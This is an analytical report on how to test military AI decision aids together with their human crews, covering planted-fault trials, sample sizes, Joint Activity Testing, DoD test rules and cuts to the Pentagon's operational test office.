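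The Pentagon's guidebook would not fill this gap for aided target recognition, because it excludes decision aids that do not physically act. Hay argues that nobody knows how strongly automation bias will affect Army units under combat stress. He wants the Army to test its units with AI at its combat training centres, where experimenters could vary fatigue and tempo. Those centres already run long exercises against a live opposing force, so a planted AI fault would be fairly easy to hide among the many other problems.

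### Each crew can be surprised only once

Once a crew discovers a planted fault, it will look for the next one. In a simulator study from around 1980, pilots reacted faster the second time they found an aircraft on the runway. Each crew therefore provides only one good data point on how operators respond to a surprising event.

If a share p of all crews would fail, the chance that at least one of n crews fails in the trial is:

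Chance of seeing a failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of crews that would fail | Chance of seeing a failure with 8 crews | Crews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 20% | 83% | 14 |
| 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 5% | 34% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 299 |

Small trials are good at finding common failures but poor at showing that a system is safe. If crews miss a first event about as often as the pilots in the pooled studies, five crews are enough to show a problem. But if none of eight crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, because at that rate eight crews in a row would succeed 5% of the time. With more crews, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of crews.

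The sample criterion for aircraft-labelling software should be reconsidered for this reason. Twelve crews each meet five mislabelled friendly aircraft, and the calculated 5% limit on the failure rate assumes that all 60 encounters are independent. But a crew that discovers the first wrong label will check the others more carefully. If only the first encounter surprises each crew, the failure rate could be as high as 22% even if no crew fails in those twelve encounters.

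Comparing two designs takes even more crews. If half of all crews miss a silent fault with the old display and 23% miss it with the new one, a trial would need about 50 crews with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

When few crews are available, testers can use a crew for another surprise event if it never discovered the first one. In Foyle and Hooey's study, pilots who drove past the unexpected stop lights without noticing them got no feedback, so they never learned of the lights. Testers can also give different crews different final events, though fewer crews then face each event. With 30 crews and three events, ten crews face each one, which gives a 65% chance of exposing a failure that affects one crew in ten.

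Routine training is probably the best source of extra crews. A force with 60 air-defence crews could put the same silent fault into one ordinary simulator session per crew and have 60 data points within a year. Crews talk to one another, so the testers would have to run the sessions close together or disguise the fault differently each time.

### Expectant crews, cost and events nobody imagined

Participants in a trial know they are being watched, even if they are given a cover story. One reader of Schneier's post wondered whether this explained the Israeli result, since the paper mentions reports that operators of a real targeting system approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Crews that expect an event are probably more careful, so their failures are much stronger evidence than their successes. In one experiment described by Newman and Foyle, twelve pilots each met 16 events,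 so they must soon have learned to expect them. They still missed 36% of events when using a head-up display and 26% with ordinary instruments. Repeated events can therefore give a rough minimum for the failure rate, at far less cost than one event per crew.

The simulator time required is a fair objection to the rest. If each crew needs two days for its twelve missions, 29 crews occupy a simulator for nearly twelve working weeks. Shorter sessions help. Newman and Foyle reviewed a plan to test whether a crew would fly into high ground by simulating an entire flight from Montreal to the Caribbean, and advised simulating only the approach to the airport. Shortening a session weakens the test when the failure depends on boredom or fatigue, because the quiet hours are then part of the test.

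A computer model can also narrow the choice of events. The model by Wickens and colleagues came within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rate in all six conditions they checked. It then predicted that a lone pilot monitoring a traffic display would miss 52% of surprising events outside the window, rising to 83% if the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure. Testers can use such predictions to choose which combination of events to try first, but the predictions are too rough to set a pass mark.

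Testers cannot inject an event that nobody has thought of, but trials can leave room for one. An opposing team with freedom to improvise will try things that the test plan left out, and some of the most useful faults happen by accident. The gyroscope error that misaligned the head-up display in flight was unplanned, and it revealed a danger that the simulator test had missed. It is better to record every unplanned fault, score the crew's response by the same criteria as for planted faults, and then inject the fault deliberately with the next crew. Many test teams would instead have repaired the gyroscope, discarded the run and started again.

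## Measuring how team performance declines as tasks get harder

A planted fault tests how a crew copes with one sudden problem. Missions also get harder gradually, as more aircraft arrive or an enemy jams another radio channel. A crew that copes with twenty aircraft may lose track of thirty, and a trial with twenty aircraft in every run would not reveal this.

Joint Activity Testing measures performance across a range of difficulty. Its developers began work on it in 2020, especially for medical and defence settings, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Testers rank scenarios from easy to hard, and people work through the whole range with and without the machine. The testers then plot performance against difficulty on a Joint Performance Graph. The graph can cover speed as well as accuracy, which matters because a team may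 stay accurate on hard tasks only by slowing down.

### Reading the graph

The graph has one line for people alone and another for people with the machine. If the aided line slopes gently downwards, the team gets a little worse with each increase in difficulty, and its members have some warning before it fails. If the line drops suddenly, the team is brittle, meaning it works well up to a certain level of difficulty and collapses just beyond it. The aided line may also start above the unaided line and later cross below it, in which case people do better without the machine on tasks harder than the crossing point.

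Morey, Marquisee and colleagues presented a method for analysing such graphs in *Predicting Graceful Extensibility of Human-Machine Systems* (2020). *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to adapt further when surprises push it to its limits. The analysis is meant to anticipate how a team will perform in untested scenarios, which Ohio State University describes as a main aim of the whole approach.

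### An average that hides a collapse

In an invented example, air-defence crews work with software that labels aircraft. A run succeeds if the crew stops the attack without firing on a friendly aircraft. Each level adds one difficulty to those in the previous level.

| Level | New difficulty | Success without the aid | Success with the aid | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten aircraft, with IFF working | 90% | 99% | +9 |
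| 2 | Ten more aircraft | 86% | 98% | +12 |
| 3 | Some aircraft leave their planned routes | 81% | 96% | +15 |
| 4 | A few friendly aircraft stop replying to IFF | 75% | 91% | +16 |
| 5 | The data link fails | 68% | 60% | −8 |
| 6 | Decoys fly like missiles | 60% | 42% | −18 |
| Average | | 76.7% | 81.0% | +4.3 |

Suppose the programme requires an average of at least 80%, and a better average than crews achieve alone. The aided crews meet both requirements, but the average doesn't show that they do worse than unaided crews at the two hardest levels, where they fail about half their runs. It also doesn't show the sudden drop when the data link fails. Unaided crews then lose 7 points, but aided crews lose 31 because the software keeps labelling aircraft from incomplete data.

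Weighting the levels by how often they occur in service would hide the collapse even more. If the six levels made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of missions, the aided crews would average 92.9% and the unaided crews 83.6%. These averages would no longer predict performance once an enemy learned to cut the data link.

A programme could instead require aided crews to do at least as well as unaided crews at every level. The software would then fail, but rejecting it would lose large gains at the first four levels. Crews who used it there and switched it off at levels 5 and 6 would average 85.3%, higher than crews who always or never used it. This works only if they can tell when they have passed the crossing point. A failed data link is easy to notice if the console displays a warning, but many of the software's other weaknesses will not trigger one.

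### Nurses and misleading predictions

The best-known result from Joint Activity Testing comes from health care. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, the same Woods who helped develop the idea of joint cognitive systems, published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10.

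Every participant saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both. A good rating was high if the patient had become an emergency and low otherwise.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Each percentage is the change in participants' concern ratings as a share of the gap between their unaided ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies. If unaided participants rated emergencies 7 and stable patients 4, a 100% loss would lower an emergency's rating to 4, the same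 as a stable patient's.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations shown alone helped and harmed participants in the same way as predictions, but to a lesser degree. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, "swept everything else away". Participants also did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, so telling them to switch off a bad aid would not have helped much.

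Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would perform. The study also used just ten cases, so the figures for the most misleading predictions must come from only a few patients.

Professionals may be less easily misled by wrong AI advice than non-experts. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed an experiment with 223 people who had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. When the AI was wrong, 51% of their judgements were correct before they saw its advice and 44% afterwards. In a similar experiment on judging art, the accuracy of 244 non-experts fell from 51% to 34%. The tasks differed, so experience may not explain the gap. Participants in both experiments also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have reduced its influence.

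In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42). A programme could therefore make the drop in its graph smaller by teaching crews to ignore the aid, but that could also lose the gains at the easy levels.

### Military use

The published uses of Joint Activity Testing are mostly outside the armed forces. Its developers had applied it in four domains by October 2021, according to the Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab's *Joint Activity Testing*. Ohio State University names healthcare and intelligence analysis as fields of use and lists defence among the possible markets, but these sources contain no published results for a military crew.

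*EDGE*, a completed programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought tools for designing and testing interfaces that help operators adapt an automated system in abnormal situations. The Air Force scored its DASH 2 crews on speed, quantity and quality, according to the U.S. Department of War, but the published results do not separate easy problems from hard ones. Ranking the roughly 20 problems by difficulty would have allowed the Air Force to use the same runs to draw a rough graph of performance against difficulty.

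*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) describes a computer simulation of mine clearance that suggests what such a graph might show. A drone films the roads ahead of an uncrewed ground vehicle, and a human or an AI decides whether each road is clear and which one to take. The AI was faster than the human, but its accuracy varied more with terrain. Singh and Szajnfarber tried several ways of dividing the work, such as having the human approve the AI's decisions or having the AI override the human's.

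Some combinations performed outside the range between the human alone and the AI alone. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines also changed the ranking of some arrangements considerably. But the people were simulated too, and followed rules the researchers had written. For example, one virtual operator became more suspicious with each consecutive road that looked clear. The simulation is a good source of scenarios to try with soldiers, but it cannot show how they would behave.

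### Who ranks the scenarios?

The shape of the graph depends on how the tester ranks the scenarios by difficulty. A tester who ranked the minefields by mine density alone would have put large and small maps on the same level. A vendor also has an interest in influencing the ranking, since it could describe every scenario its software fails as outside normal use. The National Academies recommend field observations and interviews to learn the context of use, including the range and complexity of situations that can arise. Operators who have done the job should therefore help choose the levels.

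Adding one difficulty at a time, as in the air-defence example, largely establishes the order of the levels without relying on anyone's opinion, but it doesn't show how much harder each level is than the last. A steep drop in performance between two levels may only mean that the step between them was large. Comparing the results with those of unaided crews helps check for this, because both groups face the same step. The aided crews' 31-point drop at level 5 is alarming because unaided crews lost only 7 points there.

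Liu gives a good example of why that check matters. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, scores on cases with wrong AI advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six groups and were strongly related to task complexity. This was mostly because the complex trips were harder to begin with, rather than because complexity made people more vulnerable to bad advice. Scores on the answers people gave before they saw the advice had varied in much the same way. The average score was 47% before the advice and 46% after it, and once Liu adjusted for the first answers, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant.

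Testers can also rank scenarios by how often unaided crews fail them, but they then need a second group of unaided crews for the baseline. Some scenarios will look hard only because the first group was unlucky. If testers reuse that group's scores as the baseline, aided crews will seem to do better on those scenarios even if the aid does nothing.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines

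Tasks that are hard for software may be easy for people, so a single difficulty ranking may not fit both. In the nursing study, the algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and participants got those cases wrong when they came with misleading predictions.

If testers rank scenarios only by how hard they are for humans, the average score on easy scenarios can hide such failures. Suppose the software is wrong in one level 1 scenario in ten. Aided crews succeed in 99% of the scenarios where it is right but only 50% of those where it is wrong. Their overall score at level 1 is 94%, above the 90% that crews achieve alone, so the graph shows a benefit. But in the scenarios where the software is wrong, the aid has lowered their success rate by 40 percentage points.

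Testers therefore need two scales, one for how hard the scenario is for unaided people and one for how good the machine's output is. They can easily measure the second by running the software on every scenario beforehand. The nursing study's main comparison, between the best and worst predictions, used this second scale. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) reports that the researchers have since set two minimum requirements for evaluating AI in safety-critical work. Testers must evaluate people and AI together, and must cover both strong and weak AI performance. Three levels on each scale would make nine combinations, and each needs enough runs to give a stable score.

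### How many runs a curve needs

Plotting a curve of performance against difficulty takes many more runs than estimating an average, because each difficulty level needs enough runs for its own estimate. If crews succeed in 12 of 20 runs at one level, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A curve through six such estimates could show a false collapse in performance or hide a real one.

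In the air-defence example, testers would need about 120 runs with the aid and 120 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point gap at level 6. For the same chance of detecting the 8-point gap at level 5, they would need about 560 of each. Even 240 runs at each of the six levels would total 1,440. With 24 crews and 15 minutes per run, each crew would spend 15 hours in the simulator.

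Military testers rarely have that many people. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that "one might at best get tens of test participants for most systems". Ohio State's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants. The nursing study reached 462 by linking participation to students' coursework. If spread evenly, its 4,620 ratings would give about 115 for each patient in each condition. Armed forces could similarly collect test runs during routine training.

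Testers can start with a few runs at every level, look for the region where the lines seem to cross, and put most of the remaining runs there. A graded score, such as the nurses' ratings or the time to a correct decision, usually needs fewer runs than a pass-or-fail score.

The order of the runs can also change the curve. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the AI's advice dropped from 80% correct to 20% correct after 20 decisions. People chose good moves 70% of the time just before the change, 21% in the next five decisions, and 33% in the last five, as some began to adapt. The judgements they made before seeing the advice stayed about as good throughout. A crew that reaches level 5 after an hour of excellent labels will probably do worse there than one that has already seen the software fail. Giving each crew the levels in a different mixed order keeps this effect from distorting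 the curve, and a few separate runs can jump straight from level 1 to level 6 to measure it.

### From the curve to the field

Extrapolating to harder tasks is the most ambitious part of the method and the hardest to justify. In the air-defence example, a tester who stopped at level 4 would have seen scores of 99%, 98%, 96% and 91%, and might have predicted a score in the 80s at level 5. The actual score is 60%. A smooth curve is weak evidence about what happens when a new kind of difficulty begins, so testers should keep raising the difficulty in the simulator until the team fails.

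AI Frontiers reports that every Joint Activity Test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities in technologies that had all looked impressive when tested alone. This supports using the method to find problems, but it doesn't show that the method can predict how often those problems will occur in service. An outside review, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024), called the group's work promising but "not yet definitive". Testers also can't save time by replacing the crews with software, because there is no validated way to simulate how people will behave in these teams, according to Helmer and colleagues.

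The developers acknowledge that the method takes expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. They have developed a companion method, Joint Activity Monitoring, which unobtrusively measures performance after a system enters service, an approach McCarthy particularly valued. An air-defence unit could use it to check the trial's curve by recording the number of aircraft, the state of the IFF and the data link, and the crew's result in each exercise. If crews succeed in 80% of exercises at level 3, rather than the 96% predicted from the trial, the unit should not trust the trial's score for level 4 either.

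## Fitting joint tests into acquisition: rules, timing and independence

A joint test is most useful while engineers can still change the system and officials can still refuse to buy it. Whether the test happens that early depends largely on the buyer's rules and on who can object to a weak test plan.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the most specific binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate how the AI model interacts with "the human-machine team", and the programme's test strategy must explain how. Testers must also collect data on whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its expected limits, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers can cite this requirement to justify planting faults in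 a trial.

The manual leaves the programme to decide the team's pass mark, the minimum number of crews to test, and whether to compare crews with and without the aid. It lists workload as a measure, but defines it as how much work "the system can handle" rather than how busy the operator is.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover a battle-planning aid built on a language model, although operators may have more to check in a written plan than in a box drawn around a detected vehicle.

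Autonomous weapons also come under Directive 3000.09, which sets testing rules and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The original 2012 version listed failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The 2023 version requires testers to repeat earlier tests after a software change to check that critical safety features still work, and to test any new operating state. A retrained target recogniser may have the same operating states as before, so this rule would not necessarily lead to a new trial with crews.

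The Department of Defense's guidebooks for developmental testers are advisory. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes testing of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's real reliability) as critical for avoiding costly rework. In its later guidebook on autonomous systems, the department acknowledged that its measures of such teams were "not yet comprehensive or mature".

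The Chief Digital and AI Office's guidance divides testing into four parts: the AI model, its integration with other equipment, its integration with people, and operational testing. A joint test could belong to either of the last two, so a plan should name one person responsible for it.

Some of these rules were changing in 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as the latest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then required an update by 3 September and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The memorandum also required standard test methods for national-security AI and directed the department to bring its other AI policies into line, so the manual may change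 too. A test plan from early 2026 may cite rules that no longer apply. The memorandum defines reliability and robustness as properties of a system, but does not define a term for how well the system and its operators perform together.

British and NATO principles are broader and give a tester less to measure than the American manual does. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI principles require that the relevant people understand a system's outputs and that the system be demonstrably reliable. JSP 936, a directive the ministry published in November 2024, puts those principles into practice. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life, and for appropriate interaction between people and machines. Neither set exempts generative AI. NATO members buy most of their weapons separately, so a coalition can field systems that have passed quite different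 tests.

### When to run each test

In December 2025, GAO reported that Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked four leading practices: involving testers early, testing repeatedly, using detailed digital models, and collecting user feedback throughout development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and disagreed with one. A schedule for joint testing could include all four practices.

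| Stage | Work on the human-machine team | What the programme needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Analysts and operators use STPA to look for unsafe interactions | A list of scenarios, a draft joint pass mark and contract terms for testing |
| Design | A few operators try one duty at a time in a simple simulator, such as checking cues or taking back control | Fixes for the problems they found |
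| Before the production decision | Ordinary crews do the whole task, with faults planted among routine missions | A team that meets the joint pass mark |
| Operational testing | Typical units use the finished system with their own radios, procedures and duties | Results close to those from the simulator |
| In service | Units record results in exercises, and testers check every update | A decision on whether the update needs a new joint test |

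Simulator sessions during design, which testers call part-task simulation, are cheap because they need neither a full crew nor finished software. They can show that operators misread an alert, but not whether a crew will notice it while also handling radio calls.

The buyer has to settle contract terms first because a company can charge heavily for access the buyer forgot to request. The manual tells testers to help the programme obtain the models, training data and software emulations. A joint test also needs a way to inject faults, a timestamped log of modes and control authority, and a copy of every version units have used.

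The trial must leave time for repairs. If a programme plans its production decision for month 30, it could run the injected-event trial in month 24, spend four months on fixes and use the last two for a second trial with new crews. A first trial in month 29 would leave officials to choose between delaying the programme and ignoring the result.

### Which updates need a new joint test

The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for new operational testing after a system enters service, but leaves the choice of criteria open. The White House memorandum makes that choice more urgent by ordering faster adoption of the newest models from several vendors. It also gives testers some help by requiring contracts or other safeguards to prevent companies from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

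Better accuracy alone does not justify skipping tests with crews. Suppose software labels 10,000 aircraft tracks and gets 800 wrong. Crews catch 60% of the errors, so 320 remain. An update corrects 600 of the old errors but introduces 300 on tracks that the old version labelled correctly, which leaves the software with 500 errors and raises its accuracy from 92% to 95%.

Crews still catch 60% of the 200 old errors, leaving 80. But they have learned to trust the software on the other tracks, so they catch only 10% of the 300 new errors, leaving 270. The team now ends up with 350 wrong labels instead of 320.

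Testers can check for this danger before they book any crews. They run both versions on the same recorded tracks, count the differences and assume that crews would catch none of the new errors:

Worst-case change in team errors = new errors − (corrected errors × share of them that crews used to miss)

In the example, this gives 300 − (600 × 40%), or 60 more errors, so the update needs a joint test. With 200 new errors, the team would make 40 fewer errors even if crews caught none of the new ones. The share has to describe the errors that the update corrects, because if crews already caught nearly all of those, correcting them helps the team very little.

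The sum assumes that crews treat all other tracks as they did before. They may check less carefully as the software improves, so a programme also needs a joint test at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year. The full rule could look like this:

| What has changed | Test before release |
|---|---|
| Displays, alerts, modes, controls or what the software may do without asking | Joint test of every duty the change affects |
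| The software labels more friendly aircraft as hostile | Joint test |
| The worst-case sum is above zero | Short joint test on tracks where the versions differ |
| The number of cues, or the share that are wrong, has changed by more than a quarter | Short joint test |
| The terrain, the enemy or the unit's procedures | Joint test, even if the software is the same |
| None of these | Component test only |

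Testers should compare each update with the last version that crews tested, because ten small updates could each pass a comparison with the one before and still add up to a large change. A short test might use six crews who know the old version and give each of them ten of the new errors among ordinary tracks. Those sixty cases would measure the catch rate to within about 13 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if crews become more careful after the first error. Even if every monthly update needed such a test, each crew in a force of 60 would take part only a little more than once a year.

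When a repair is urgent, for example because an enemy has learned to deceive the software, a commander may reasonably release it at once, tell crews what has changed and run the joint test within a month. The manual also requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version. Crews need a warning about that change too, because they may have adapted to the newer version.

### The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

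The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon office that independently oversees operational testing. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025) cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The order put the savings at more than $300 million a year. DefenseScoop reported that Hegseth wanted to ensure "that warfighters get what they need faster".

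Counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office had regained some posts by January, but its land warfare team, which had 19 before the order, still had only five.

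Over the same period, the office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. By GAO's breakdown, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six, then fell to just under four. Some programmes left the list because they had ended or merged, so the cuts do not explain the whole reduction.

The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in areas they did not know well. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months after the contractor stopped work. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These officers had a stake in the answer, and they were describing a risk, not an actual weapon failure. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

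Former senior defence officials made a similar criticism in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, though they accepted that the cut could speed up fielding. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter in which Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the department had still not produced an analysis to justify the cuts or addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy. By then, Congress had passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the test office to do its job.

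The office also removed its annual reports from public view that summer. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That is a reasonable concern about new reports, but a weaker reason to hide old ones, which had been public for years and which the watchdog group POGO has reposted. Without future reports, outsiders will find it harder to learn which crews and systems failed together.

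The manual's most important effect on joint testing may be in programmes that DOT&E does not oversee. Exceptions to the manual's rules need the director's approval only if the system is on the oversight list. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, which lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. An AI aid that takes this route could reach units without anyone outside its own service having examined how crews behave when the aid is wrong.

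Independent testers cannot fix a weapon by themselves. The Army took Patriot to war in 2003 even though earlier tests had shown that it endangered friendly aircraft. A larger test office might have found the problem again, but someone with authority over the programme would still have needed to act on it.

### The case for fielding early

People can also die because a weapon arrives late. Once it is in service, its users will discover problems that no tester imagined, and they will complete far more missions than a trial includes. If a failure occurs once in 2,000 missions, a trial of 40 missions has a 2% chance of including it, while fifty units that each complete 100 missions have a 92% chance of encountering it. Fast feedback helps developers, as it did in the Air Force's MASH experiment.

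But feedback reveals only the failures that users notice and report. Several of the breast-screening readers did not notice that the software was missing more cancers, and the watch on USS Gettysburg never received reports of the ship's IFF faults. When an aid helps to aim weapons, a problem may not become clear until a pilot has been killed.

The risk depends on what a unit does with the software, so a programme can release it in stages. A target recogniser could go to units early for sorting recorded video, where a person can correct a mistake the next day. The same software would need to pass a joint trial before anyone used it to choose targets during an attack. Meanwhile, developers should study the logs as well as complaints, and units should plant known errors in their exercises to see how many their operators catch.

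### A checklist for outside reviewers

A reviewer with little time should start with the last three rows, because a programme can run an excellent trial and still ignore the results.

| Question | What the plan should contain |
|---|---|
| Does the score cover people and software together? | A joint pass mark, a baseline and a separate limit on the worst errors, all dated before the first trial |
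| Where did the scenarios come from? | Hazard analysis, past losses and interviews with operators |
| Are the crews typical? | Ordinary units with standard training, including some people who recently used the older system |
| Can testers separate the aid's effect from the difficulty of the task? | Matched scenarios with and without the aid, in a balanced order |
| Will crews meet wrong advice and silent faults without warning? | Mostly routine missions, and a fault schedule that the crews have not seen |
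| Does the trial cover changes of control? | Every urgent transfer, lost links halfway through, and attempts at transfers that should be impossible |
| Do the missions become hard enough? | Difficulty that rises until the team fails, with separate results for each level |
| Are there enough crews? | A calculation of the highest failure rate that the trial could miss |
| Is there time to fix problems? | Several months between the trial and the production decision, and new crews for a second trial |
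| Who can object? | A named official outside the programme office who approves the plan, sees the raw data and reports separately |
| What happens after a bad result? | A person and a deadline for each problem, and a warning to units if the system enters service before the repair |
| What happens after an update? | A written rule for retesting, advance notice from the vendor and a copy of the last version that crews tested |
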